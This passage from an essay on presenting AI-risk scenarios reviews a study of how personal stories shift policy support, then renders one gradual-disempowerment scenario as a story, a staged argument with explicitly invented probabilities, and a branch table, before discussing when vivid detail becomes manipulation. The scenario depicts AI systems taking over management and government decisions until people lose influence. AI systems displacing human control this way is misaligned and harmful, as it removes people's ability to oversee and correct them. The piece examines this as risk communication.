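| Support for policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not reliable) | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.38 puts the average participant above about 65% of the comparison group, if the answers follow a bell curve. Both topics came to feel closer by similar amounts, but support for policy rose much more on satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about thirty times as much news coverage. If so, personal stories could be especially persuasive about AI takeover, because many people have never thought about it.

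The comparison with the science expert's story is not quite fair, because that story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, while the personal one was about a patient who could not get care. Some of the difference could come from one story describing a success and the other a threat. The researchers also took all their measurements straight afterwards, so the results don't show how long the effects last.

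Concrete details drew both praise and criticism. The 14-month wait was among the features people praised most often, but also among those they criticised most often, because some found it unbelievable. In the satellite experiment, one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Such complaints were more common in that experiment, yet support for policy also rose more. People can evidently find parts of a story implausible and still be persuaded.

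Some participants became so absorbed in their own troubles that they lost sight of the policy. That could be a particular problem for scenarios of gradual disempowerment, because a story about losing your job to AI would make the start of the process feel close, but not the later stage in which governments no longer need anyone's taxes. But the method did help people notice how much they relied on satellites, such as when paying by card, and it might also show them how many decisions they already leave to software.

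The study is evidence about attention and persuasion. It did not test whether participants judged the risk accurately, because nobody asked them how likely an attack was or compared their answers with a known risk. The same method could presumably raise concern about a danger that doesn't exist.

### One scenario in three formats

The same material can look quite different as a story, an argument and a set of branches. Here is a short story of gradual disempowerment:

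> In 2030 a government lets AI systems draft its budget because they write better drafts and finish them overnight. Companies that still have human managers lose customers to those that don't. By 2036 most tax comes from automated firms, and when the remaining office workers go on strike, hardly anything stops. Members of parliament still vote on laws, but nobody has time to read more than the summaries. In 2041 a new prime minister promises to give decisions back to people. Her advisers show her that the country would go bankrupt within a year because its neighbours would not do the same. She drops the plan, and elections continue without changing very much.

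The story explains why sensible people might go along with each step, and the prime minister's defeat is easy to remember. But it doesn't show where events could have gone differently. Readers also can't tell from it that the strike and the budget are incidental, while the loss of dependence on human workers is essential.

As a staged argument, the outcome is that by 2050 people in most rich countries have permanently lost the power to change major decisions. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

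1. AI can do most of the work of managers and officials more cheaply than people can (70%).
2. Companies and governments hand most of their decisions over to it (60%).
3. They no longer need people's work or taxes enough to have to listen to them (50%).
4. People fail to agree on limits while they can still enforce them (50%).

The total is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 10%. A sceptic can see which step to dispute in this version, but it hides the competition that drives the process, so the second step may look like foolishness. It also leaves out other routes, such as a ruler who uses AI to ignore the public long before machines do most of the work. The total also looks more precise than it is. Raising every probability by ten points gives about 20%, and lowering each by the same amount gives about 5%.

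The same numbers also give a set of branches:

| Where events turn | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 fails | AI remains a tool for narrower tasks | 30% |
| Step 2 fails | AI is capable, but people keep most decisions | 28% |
| Step 3 fails | AI makes most decisions, but institutions still need people | 21% |
| Step 4 fails | People agree on limits in time | 10.5% |
| No step fails | People permanently lose their influence | 10.5% |

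The table shows that people keep some influence in four of the five outcomes, for quite different reasons, but it doesn't show how gradual the process would be. A country could hand over its economy and keep its courts, or agree on limits and abandon them ten years later. If a writer turned each row into a story of equal length, readers might also forget that the first outcome is almost three times as likely as the last.

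A presenter could use all three, starting with the story to hold people's attention and showing the table straight after it. Nobody has tested that order, and the story might well leave a misleading impression that persists after people see the numbers.

### When vividness becomes manipulation

A vivid description can legitimately be used to help people understand how bad an outcome would be. Someone who has read about a hospital running out of beds understands an epidemic better than someone who has seen only a death toll. But such a description also tends to make the epidemic seem more likely, although it contains no evidence about its likelihood.

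A speaker manipulates her audience when she relies on people mistaking vividness for probability. For example, she might add a child's name and a last phone call to a misuse scenario because she knows these details will make an attack seem more probable. One test is whether her method would still work if she told the audience why she had chosen them. If she defends the method by saying that the danger is real and has been ignored for years, a campaigner who thinks AI regulation would lead to deaths could use the same defense for an equally moving story about a patient who dies waiting for a cure. The public would then be choosing between the two positions based on how well each side tells a story.

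Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make "real or manufactured risks feel personally relevant". They argue that it is less dangerous than content people passively consume, because participants write their own stories and can reject any suggestion. They also told participants about the scenario in advance, but admit that others might not. This disclosure is a real safeguard. Having participants write their own stories may not protect them, however, because people may be less suspicious of a conclusion they helped to write, as Connell's students seemed to be.

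Abstract language can also bias an audience. Like the hard-to-picture symptoms of the invented disease, it can make a real danger easy to ignore, so a company that wants to avoid regulation has reason to prefer it. Speakers can also make the same risk sound more or less alarming by choosing the period over which they state it. Convergence Analysis points out that a 1% chance of catastrophe each year amounts to about 63% over a century.

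Researchers could test formats for presenting scenarios on dangers whose frequency is known, such as floods or industrial accidents. One group would read a vivid story about the danger, another a dry summary, and a third a table of the ways it could unfold. All three would then estimate how often it happens. The results would show which formats lead people to overestimate or underestimate a risk, and by how much.
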